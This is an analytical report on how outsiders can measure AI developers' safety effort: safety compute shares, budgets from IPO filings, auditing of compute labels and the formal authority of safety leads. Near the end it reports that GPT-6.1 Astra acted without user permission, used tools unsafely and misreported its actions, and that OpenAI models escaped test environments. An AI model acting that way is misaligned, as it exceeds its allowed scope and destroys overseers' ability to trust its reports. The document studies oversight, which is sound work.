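In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported on its compute allocation, research automation and oversight of AI agents. About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Mint reports that the week ran from 13 to 20 July.

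This 6 percent is more useful than OpenAI's 20 percent because it has a stated denominator and period. Both are easily lost when others report the figure. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same figures as 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". This changes the denominator from research compute to all compute and narrows safety work to monitoring. If all research takes 55 percent of a company's compute, as in Gan's reference scenario, 6 percent of research compute is 3.3 percent of the company's total.

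By that week in July 2026, three years after its pledge, OpenAI owed 0.7 percent under the fixed reading. Anthropic's roughly 3 percent would be more than four times that share, and about a sixth of what Altman's wording implies. The comparison is rough because the companies define safety work differently and the 55 percent is an assumption.

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability. But one week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the week and classified the compute itself. The company plans to publish such measures regularly and to have outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. If it does, readers can see whether 6 percent was typical. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

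### Estimating compute from outside

For other developers, outsiders can estimate total compute, the denominator of the share, fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five developers use for research and development and for inference. The estimates cover the compute a developer uses rather than owns, because some developers rent most of their chips from cloud companies.

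Chips differ so much in computing power that counting them is not enough, so Epoch AI converts everything into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful, so a count of chips would have missed about a third of the growth.

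Developers' total compute remains uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if a leaked document gave the exact amount of compute OpenAI used for safety, the share would still depend on where in that range the total fell. For example, an amount equal to 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the low end would be 3.3 percent at the high end.

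Compute spent on safety is harder to measure than total compute, because safety research is part of research and development, along with everything else that improves models. Purchase records can help outsiders estimate how many chips a company has, and usage and revenue may help them estimate how many of those chips serve customers, but none of this data shows whether a given experiment was about deception or coding.

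Chan and colleagues propose the distribution of compute as Metric 12 and consider it one of the two metrics that outsiders could most feasibly estimate from public sources. As a precedent for outside estimates, they cite 2025 work by Josh You, the Epoch AI researcher whose spending figures appear above, that breaks down OpenAI's compute by use. His work is a good model for separating research compute from compute used to serve customers, but safety needs a separate figure, and only the company has the records to provide it.

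Chan and colleagues suggest that governments use confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. Combined figures would protect trade secrets, but they would also hide which developers lag behind. If three developers of equal size devote 1, 5 and 12 percent of their compute to safety, the published figure would be 6 percent.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2026 several people proposed requiring developers to give safety a certain share of their compute. According to Gan's summary, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Its plan would also set a monthly ceiling on risk and limit which models a developer may use for research.

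Dean and Larsen, whose proposal the AI Futures Project also published, focus on reducing capability research. In their example, its share of compute falls from 66 to 20 percent, while customers get 51 percent. That leaves 29 percent for safety research, misuse classifiers and idle chips. A cap like this doesn't guarantee that any of the freed compute goes to safety, so a minimum for safety is presumably useful as well.

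*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more modest proposal. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and the post puts the strongest public model at 169. The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. This is a weak basis, since spending on a plant's safety equipment is little evidence of how much compute alignment research can use. But ptd is mainly arguing for a commitment with a definite trigger, and admits that 25 percent so late looks like "a bad joke" next to the AI Futures Project's demands. Gan cites an earlier academic proposal that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use.

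### Who should give up the chips

A minimum safety share has to come out of something else. Gan asks whether customers or capability researchers should give up the compute. His reference scenario starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Capability, $F$, then advances at the rate

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $x$ is capability research's share of compute, $K$ is total compute and $\phi(F)$ represents how much a more capable model speeds up research. Gan's scenario sets $\varepsilon$ to one half, which means that research slows by less than the compute it loses. If capability research drops from 50 to 40 percent, its pace falls by about 11 percent. If safety gets those ten points, its share triples.

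Taking chips from capability research delays every new capability. This gives safety researchers more time to learn before each one arrives, but keeps the world at each dangerous level of capability for longer and makes customers wait for better models. Taking chips from serving customers avoids these delays, but customers lose services immediately.

Whether the compute for extra safety research should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips after capability reaches the model's endpoint. If customers would then have more than 63.5 percent of all compute, finishing sooner is valuable to them, and the extra compute should come only from their share. Below that threshold, some should also come from capability research. Customers would have 95 percent if they could use all the freed chips and 45 percent if they could use none.

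The answer also depends on the starting split. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan notes that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The 50/5/45 split seems to describe that developer poorly, and the conclusion changes with the split.

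Gan also estimates the effect of spending extra compute on safety. In the main comparison, customers give up services worth about two months of the takeoff period, the 18 months in which capability climbs to the endpoint. Spending the freed compute on safety early in that period reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower.

The 75 and 25 percent probabilities of catastrophe are assumptions, and the model calculates only the reduction in risk. If $H$ is the risk added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. $H$ falls by slightly less than half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the high-risk case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the low-risk case. The size of the reduction depends on how much safety researchers are assumed to learn from a given share of compute, which nobody has measured. Gan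 describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, so an independent replication would be useful.

The 63.5 percent threshold does not change with the initial risk, so the conclusion about who should contribute is more robust than the one about how much safer everyone would be. The case for acting early is also fairly intuitive, since safety knowledge acquired at the start reduces all the later risks. One schedule that the Superalignment team thought possible would instead use 1 or 2 percent for three years and leave most of the compute for the fourth.

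Gan finds that a regulator would lose little by fixing a constant share of compute for safety before knowing how productive safety research will be, which is encouraging for proposals that set a minimum. The finding does not hold when safety work also advances capability, as much of it does.

### Checking what chips are for

Chips can be counted because they are physical objects that someone has to buy, house and power. Gan cites research suggesting that monitoring them could verify rules about large training runs. The purpose of a run is harder to establish. Two teams could train the same model to follow instructions more closely, one to stop it from ignoring its operators and the other to sell it to banks, and the chips would run nearly identical computations.

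An auditor therefore needs the company's internal records. Dean and Larsen propose that developers log every job on their chips, including how long it ran and who started it. The log would also include the code and data for research jobs, and transcripts for inference jobs unless the customer has a no-retention agreement. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

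The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as not advancing capability, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the sample would more often than not include none. Even when the sample included a mislabelled project, someone would have to recognise it from the company's own description.

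Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against a developer with strong reasons to cheat, which might run capability research on chips outside its official records or label it as something else. They also point out that mislabelling can happen without any intent to deceive, since a rule that rewards one label encourages people to find reasons to use it. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

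If that means 6 percent of all compute, the possible error would be small enough to confirm that capability research had fallen from 66 to 20 percent, but larger than a safety share like Anthropic's, making the estimate useless for checking it. A cap on capability research may therefore be easier to enforce than a small minimum for safety.

Even with better records, a company would have to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 4 go to work that helps only safety, 90 to work that helps only capability, and 6 to work that helps both equally. The safety share is 4 percent if the company counts the mixed work as capability, 7 percent if it splits that work evenly, and 10 percent if it counts all of it as safety.

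Anthropic counted work that was an even mix of safety and capability as capability work. Dean and Larsen also count any work that improves capability, even if its main purpose is safety. Their rule makes it harder to pass off product research as safety work. But it also penalises useful safety research that improves the model, and a developer near its cap on capability compute might drop that research first. If the rule is instead a minimum safety share with a generous definition of safety, a developer could meet it by relabelling work it was already going to do.

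OpenAI's 2023 plan is hard to classify under any of these rules. Its central goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and such a system could probably do capability research as well. OpenAI could have spent the full 20 percent on building it, and an auditor using Dean and Larsen's definition might still have classified almost all of that compute as capability research.

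## Safety budgets and what financial filings show

A safety budget combines staff and compute into one figure by pricing both. The best-known target comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. "Ethical use" could include work on privacy or discrimination, which matters but does little to keep a model under its developer's control. A developer might therefore reach a third while spending very little on alignment research.

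To compare a developer with the target, an outsider needs to know its total R&D spending and how much of it went to safety. Anthropic's 2026 share offering revealed much about its total R&D spending but almost nothing about how much went to safety.

### Anthropic opens its books

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its offering documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. It filed publicly on 26 October, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

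A company that sells shares to the US public has to publish audited accounts and describe the main risks to investors. It is liable for false statements in these documents, so their figures are more trustworthy than those in a company blog post. The accounts have to include total R&D expense, but the company does not have to report safety research separately.

Anthropic's three main costs are serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). All three include compute costs. The last two rows of the table are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

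| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Gan is right that at least 73 percent of the spending went to something other than serving paying customers, who accounted for $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion, or 26.6 percent. But not all of the rest went to capability research. Excluding free users leaves between 66 and 73 percent of the spending. If 6 percent of that was safety work, as in Anthropic's sample week in July, capability research took between 62 and 69 percent, and excluding Anthropic's internal use of Claude would lower both figures. Anthropic's accounts therefore don't show whether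 the company is above or below Gan's 64 percent line, as he partly concedes.

The filing also allowed a check on an earlier outside estimate. In February 2026, Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that R&D made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. According to Gan, the filing implies that at least 62 percent of that year's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That share includes some compute for free users, so the two figures are consistent.

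Total R&D expense also includes salaries. Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its costs were about $17 billion. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, about $5.5 billion of that went to serving customers, partner fees and marketing. The remaining $11.4 billion or so covers both R&D and administration, so it is an upper limit for R&D.

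Anthropic's headcount is also much clearer than before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a figure from the filing of about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Anthropic once expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work in security and related jobs, which would now be 265 to 530 people.

### No line for safety

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that in the draft filing Reuters saw in September, Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. Safety is also not one of the three main costs in the public version. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement in that version that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". He describes the labels behind Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety as best-effort.

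Anthropic's draft IPO filing discussed risks at far greater length than spending. Risks took up roughly 80 of its 261 pages of main text, compared with 48 for the business itself. One risk is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research could advance capabilities "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Anthropic also warned that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and researchers, and that its returns are unclear.

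Such warnings are weak evidence of safety capacity. A company lists risks partly so that investors cannot later sue it for hiding them, and it can do this without spending anything to reduce them. On the other hand, thezvi thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down how much it would give up for safety. That seems plausible, because a company has a reason to understate such sacrifices to investors and to stress them to regulators or recruits.

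Some safety costs would not appear in the accounts even if safety had its own line. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace, according to Gan. It had also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. If a release that would have added $10 billion to annual revenue slips by a month, the developer loses about $830 million in sales but records no safety expense. That example is plausible for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to about $81 billion in October alone, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

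### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has also filed confidentially, but it does not plan to go public until 2027. Its audited accounts for 2025 still became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The Microsoft figure helps in estimating OpenAI's compute spending, but not its safety spending.

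A supplier's filing can reveal a developer's costs before the developer does. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute. Anthropic's documents were still confidential at the time. When they became public in October, they showed a cost of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, so the earlier figure was already out of date.

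### Building a budget from outside

Without a published figure, an outsider has to estimate the safety budget from its parts:

$$\text{safety budget} = N c + K p$$

Here $N$ is the number of full-time-equivalent safety staff, $c$ is the yearly cost of each, $K$ is the number of chip-hours used for safety and $p$ is the price of a chip-hour. Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff who cost $1 million each, and runs 10,000 chips on safety work all year at $2 per chip-hour. The staff cost $200 million and the chips $175 million, for a total of $375 million. At $4 per chip-hour, the total would be $550 million. The right price is not obvious, because a developer may rent some chips under long contracts and others at short notice. Anthropic says that short-term compute typically costs it more per unit.

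An outsider can estimate Anthropic's spending on safety compute without knowing the price of a chip-hour, by applying a safety share directly to the $5.93 billion spent on training, research and internal use. The table does this for the first half of 2026, using compute shares of 3, 6 and 12 percent, based on Anthropic's 6 percent. For staff, the low case uses Glass.ai's count, and the other two use 5 and 10 percent of the September headcount. The table assumes that each person costs the equivalent of $1 million to $2 million a year, including stock.

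| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 119 | 265 | 530 |
| Cost of each for six months | $0.5 million | $0.75 million | $1 million |
| Total staff cost | $60 million | $199 million | $530 million |
| Safety share of research compute | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Compute cost | $178 million | $356 million | $712 million |
| Safety budget for six months | $238 million | $555 million | $1,242 million |

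The high estimate is more than five times the low one, so the range is too wide for tracking changes from year to year but narrow enough to test the one-third target. A third of $11.4 billion is $3.8 billion, about three times the high estimate. The true target is somewhat lower because the $11.4 billion includes administration. But even if R&D consisted only of the $5.93 billion in compute and the salaries of the safety staff, the high estimate would be 19 percent of it. Anthropic almost certainly spends less than a third of its R&D budget on safety, unless "safety and ethical use" includes a lot of work that Anthropic labels capability research.

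Anthropic could afford to meet the target. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and $3.8 billion is about 3 percent of that. In November Anthropic (2026) offered another 956 million shares at $83 each, enough to raise about $79 billion before fees. Compute is scarcer, because Anthropic buys most of its capacity well in advance and customers already want more than it has. Extra money for safety would therefore add little compute for safety work in the short run unless the company also took chips from customers or capability research.

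### What a chip costs when customers are waiting

This scarcity also makes it harder to say what safety compute costs. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve them, or about $6.80 in revenue per dollar of compute. Safety's 6 percent of research compute comes to $356 million at cost, but the same chips would be worth about $2.4 billion at the prices customers pay.

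Anthropic paid $356 million for the chips, and that figure belongs in the accounts. The $2.4 billion is closer to what Anthropic gave up by not selling their output, although the next customer would probably pay less than the average one. Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue it would bring in from customers, so even the larger figure may be reasonable for Anthropic. Mixing the two would inflate safety's reported share. A developer that priced safety compute at customer rates and the rest of its R&D at cost could report safety compute as 21 percent of an $11.4 billion budget, when at cost it is 3 percent.

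Shared costs also make safety budgets hard to compare. Suppose a developer trains a model for $500 million and its safety team then runs a tenth of the experiments on it. The accountants could charge the safety team nothing, because the company would have trained the model anyway. They could charge $50 million, in line with the team's use. Or they could value the team's access at $500 million, which is what it would have paid to train such a model alone. All three methods are defensible, and the choice between them could easily affect the reported budget more than anything the safety team did that year. An outsider would need to know which method each company used, and whether it changed from year to year, to compare the figures.

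### Compute as a share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose a financial measure that avoids most of these problems because it does not try to separate safety from capability. Their Metric 13 is the capital share of AI R&D spending, mainly the proportion spent on compute instead of people. They consider it relatively easy for companies to track.

The capital share is meant to detect automation, because it rises when a company replaces researchers with AI agents and spends less on salaries and more on chips. Anthropic's total R&D spending was at most $11.4 billion, so its $5.93 billion in compute was at least 52 percent of the total if all of that compute counts as R&D.

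Metric 13 cannot isolate safety spending, because Chan and colleagues define AI R&D to include both capability research and safety and security research. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on researchers, for a capital share of 60 percent. If it moves $50 million of compute from safety to capability research, the share stays at 60 percent. If it dismisses researchers who cost $30 million, the share rises to about 62 percent, whether they worked on safety or capabilities.

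A developer could make the metric more useful by calculating it separately for safety. If $30 million of the compute and $30 million of the salaries go to safety, the capital share is 50 percent for safety and 61 percent for the rest. A widening gap over several years would suggest that capability research was automating faster than safety research, which is one of the main things Chan and colleagues want to find out. The developer would also have to report the two totals, because a safety team with one researcher and one chip could have the same capital share as a team of five hundred.

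### Money given to outsiders

Grants to outside researchers should be listed separately from a developer's internal safety budget. If a developer gives $10 million to a university for alignment research, the field gains $10 million of safety work, but the developer has no more staff to test its next model. The university's researchers may not see that model before its release, and they have no say in whether the company releases it. Adding the grant to the internal budget would also double-count it in any field-wide total that includes the university's spending.

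The same applies to a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. A large commitment might do a great deal of good without enlarging the company's safety teams.

Anthropic employees have pledged stock to charity, and the company distributes a special class of voting shares almost entirely in proportion to those pledges, according to thezvi. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that the company is worth $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the pledges could be worth more than the company's whole safety budget. But the money belongs to the charities that employees choose, which may spend it on malaria nets or animal welfare rather than AI safety.

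Gifts of model access need particular care because their retail value can far exceed what they cost the developer. If Anthropic gave researchers $1 million in Claude credits, valued at customer prices, the compute would cost it only about $150,000.

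## Measuring the authority of safety leads

A company can spend money on safety staff and chips and still ignore what the staff find. Suppose a team of ten catches 50 percent of the serious faults in new models before release, and a team of a hundred catches 90 percent. If the company acts on only 10 percent of the large team's findings, that team keeps 9 percent of the faults from reaching customers. At a company that acts on 80 percent of findings, the small team would stop 40 percent.

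Some safety staff do useful work without the power to delay a release. Engineers reduce risk by building misuse filters, and alignment researchers can publish methods that other companies adopt. That power matters most for the people who test a model and judge whether it is ready, because their results have no effect until somebody acts on them.

### The parts of authority

The authority of a safety lead, whether a person or a committee, depends on six things that insiders could check and outsiders can sometimes see.

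The reporting line is the easiest sign of a safety lead's authority to see. The lead's superior usually sets the lead's targets and hears about problems first. A chief executive can still overrule a lead who reports to them directly, but nobody in between can soften the lead's warnings.

A safety lead has more power to block or delay a release if it requires their signature, because the model stays inside the company until they sign. If the lead can only object, the company releases the model unless the lead objects in time, which is harder when release cycles are short.

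Somebody can nearly always override the safety lead, so it matters who that is and whether the override is recorded. A chief executive who has to send the board written reasons will probably override less often than one who can do it in conversation. A record would also let outsiders calculate how often the lead is overridden. If a lead recommended delaying four of twelve releases and the company went ahead with one of those four anyway, the override rate would be 25 percent.

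Direct access to the board matters when the safety lead and the chief executive disagree, because a lead who can reach the directors only through the chief executive has nobody to appeal to.

A lead also needs control of staff and compute to produce the evidence for a delay. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not control its compute. Safety teams may also have no say in whether they continue to exist. The Next Web reports that, after Superalignment, OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. The leader of Mission Alignment was given the title "chief futurist".

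Companies write less about protecting safety leads from dismissal than about any other part of their authority. In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of preparedness without a public announcement and, according to The Information, reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. The move shows how easily the company could replace the person in that job, though it may have had nothing to do with his views on safety.

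Adding these parts up into a score would be misleading. A safety lead has little authority if they hold a veto but the chief executive can replace them immediately, or if their job is secure but nobody has to consult them.

### What five developers have written down

The table compares five developers on the six parts. It relies on the Future of Life Institute's reading of their safety frameworks, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's July reorganisation. "None described" means the Institute's summary mentions no such rule, though the company may have one internally.

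| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and date | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 |
| Safety lead | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | No single role named | Director of Alignment and Risk | Only "risk owners" |
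| Reporting line | Advises OpenAI's leadership | Decides alongside the chief executive | None described | Under the Chief AI Officer | None described |
| Right to block or delay | Can only recommend | Approves relevant training and release decisions | An "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk | Can demand more tests or safeguards | None described |
| Who can override | Leadership, and a board committee above it | Chief executive makes the final determination | Unclear | Chief AI Officer | None described |
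| Record of overrides | Staff can see summaries of the group's recommendations | Decision and internal feedback go to the board and a trust | None described | Public report gives reasons for each release | Plans to publish on its adherence to the framework |
| Access to the board | Safety and Security Committee receives decisions | Board and trust receive risk reports | No board committee named | Board oversees compliance | No oversight body named |
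| Control of staff and compute | None described | Officer oversees "allocation of sufficient resources" | None described | Chief AI Officer must ensure sufficient resources | None described |
| Protection from dismissal | None described | Only against retaliation for reporting breaches | None described | Only against retaliation for reporting in good faith | None described |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to holding a veto. The officer has to approve relevant decisions, but the chief executive makes the final decision, and it is unclear from the summary what happens if the officer refuses and the chief executive wants to proceed. The Future of Life Institute also finds it unclear whether a decision can be vetoed by the board or by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

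Both do have to approve in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The officer and the chief executive cannot then decide alone. This is a good place for an extra check, because developers in a race can nearly always make that argument. But the same two executives presumably judge whether it "plays a major role" in the decision.

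OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. Employees can read summaries of the group's recommendations, within limits of confidentiality, so leadership would find it hard to reject one quietly. Expert reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index recommended removing leadership's power to override the group. That would let the group make decisions rather than only advise, although whoever appoints its members could then control it through those appointments. OpenAI's board has the strongest formal power of the five companies, since its Safety and Security Committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action".

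The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. An earlier version of DeepMind's framework gave examples of bodies that review response plans, including the AGI Safety Council. Several councils that can each block a deployment may be safer than a single officer, but each may also assume that another will object. An outsider cannot tell from the framework which is the case. The reviewers asked DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and undergo an independent audit.

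Meta's chain of command is clearer. The Director of Alignment and Risk can demand further tests, and the Chief AI Officer approves the release. Judging by the title, that officer is presumably also responsible for the quality of Meta's models. The framework does not specify whether the board can stop a release.

xAI has numerical thresholds for some risks, which most of the others lack, but nobody with the job of enforcing them. Its framework also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This is a pity, because a number can give a safety lead a good deal of authority. A lead who works with a vaguely worded threshold first has to win an argument about whether the model has crossed it.

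Safety leads at the other four companies have also lost some of the rules they could appeal to. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to riskier systems from other developers, provided it acknowledges this publicly, does not raise the overall risk of severe harm and keeps its safeguards more protective than theirs. A safety lead who asks for a delay will therefore probably have to discuss what competitors are doing.

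### Authority in practice

All of this is formal authority, granted by documents. A safety lead's actual authority shows in whose view prevails when the lead and the rest of the company disagree.

Safety leads can have less authority in practice than on paper. The Superalignment team could not get the compute that OpenAI had publicly pledged to it. Late testing can also weaken the power to block a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so a bad result would have come too late to keep the model from OpenAI's own staff. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". If a failed test blocks the model automatically, the people who want to proceed have to ask for an exception. The strength of this check depends on who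 sets the pass mark and who can waive it.

A safety lead's actual authority can also exceed their formal authority. A respected adviser with no veto may stop a release in one conversation if the chief executive trusts the adviser's judgement or fears a public resignation. This influence depends on the person, so a successor with the same title may have none.

Someone with access to the company could measure the difference by comparing what the lead recommended for each of the last ten releases with what happened. Interviewing product managers as well as safety staff would help, since product managers know whether they ever had to change a launch date.

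### One executive for research and safety

WIRED reported that OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, and that Saachi Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke as interim head of safety systems. Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. There are therefore at least two research executives between the head of safety systems and the chief executive.

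The change was probably smaller than it sounds. Safety already reported to Chen by the spring, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an article on the little-known site Intelligibberish that relays a report in The Information. OpenAI had also named Glaese, then head of alignment, and Heidecke as the two leaders of its technical safety research in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

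The case for combining the jobs is that many safety faults arise in training, where a safety head outside research has little say. If training makes a model more persistent but also more likely to exceed its instructions, an executive in charge of both research and safety can change the training while that is still easy. A separate safety head might discover the fault shortly before launch, when they can only object. The research department also controls most of the chips and many of the best engineers, and Glaese may be able to move both to safety work without negotiating with another department.

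The case against combining the two roles is that one person now has to deliver models on a faster schedule and also judge whether they are safe. When separate heads of research and safety disagree, they have to take the dispute to someone above them, which usually leaves emails and minutes. A single executive may weigh the same considerations without discussing them with anyone, which would leave no record for a board member or auditor to find, even if the executive acted in good faith.

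The arguments for combining both kinds of research under one executive mostly concern training, while the arguments against it mostly concern release. A company could therefore have one executive run both and have someone outside research, who answers to the board, decide on releases. As of June, OpenAI's framework left that decision with leadership.

Reorganising safety teams can also disrupt their work while the changes are under way. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), WIRED later reported that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when those models were escaping their test environments.

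### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The new structure was soon tested publicly. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did. But it was less "lazy" on hard tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release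 over safety concerns*.

Ray, Mint and Rai all attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming the person or committee that made it. Jain explained it in public, and the press no longer called Jain an interim head. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model (one whose files anyone could have downloaded) in July 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the delay, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The change of spokesperson doesn't show that the head of safety systems has gained power since then, because a company may also choose its spokesperson for how the message will sound.

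The public facts fit several accounts. Jain's team may have refused to approve the model and forced the leadership's decision. The leadership may have decided for itself after seeing the test results, as the framework allows. Or everyone may have agreed, in which case the decision did not test anyone's authority. It is also unclear whether the framework governed the case, because its thresholds concern capabilities that could lead to severe harm, whereas Jain spoke of a "bar" for staying within scope and reporting honestly. OpenAI has not published that bar, so it is free to change it.

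OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Companies that use Codex do not want a tool that misreports its own work. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny over its escaped agents when it made the decision, and Altman had endorsed a call for slower development earlier that month. OpenAI did not give up everything by holding the model back. It had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It also expects to keep training the base of GPT-6.1 Astra and build new models on it, as InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports. Still, a company that cared only about sales would probably not have announced this on the eve of its annual developers' conference.

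The decision at least counts against the worst fear about the July reorganisation, that a merged department would approve whatever its researchers produced. Outsiders would learn much more from knowing when the safety team first recommended against release, whether and when any executive argued for going ahead, and who made the final decision and when.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for what looks like a unilateral decision, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Even a clear answer about how much authority safety leads have would leave this objection in place, since OpenAI can take back any power it has given its safety staff.

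### Halted releases, titles and silence

A halted release is stronger evidence of authority than a title because it costs more. Any company can appoint a vice president of safety, whereas shelving a finished model means losing sales and disappointing customers. The same point can be put in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{real power})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no power})}$$

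If companies are equally likely to give someone the title of safety lead whether or not the lead has real power, the title gives an outsider no evidence of that power. Suppose, however, that a company whose lead has real power halts one release in ten, and a company whose lead has none halts one in fifty for commercial reasons. A halt is then five times as likely at the first company, so an outsider who started at even odds should put the probability of real power at 83 percent after seeing one.

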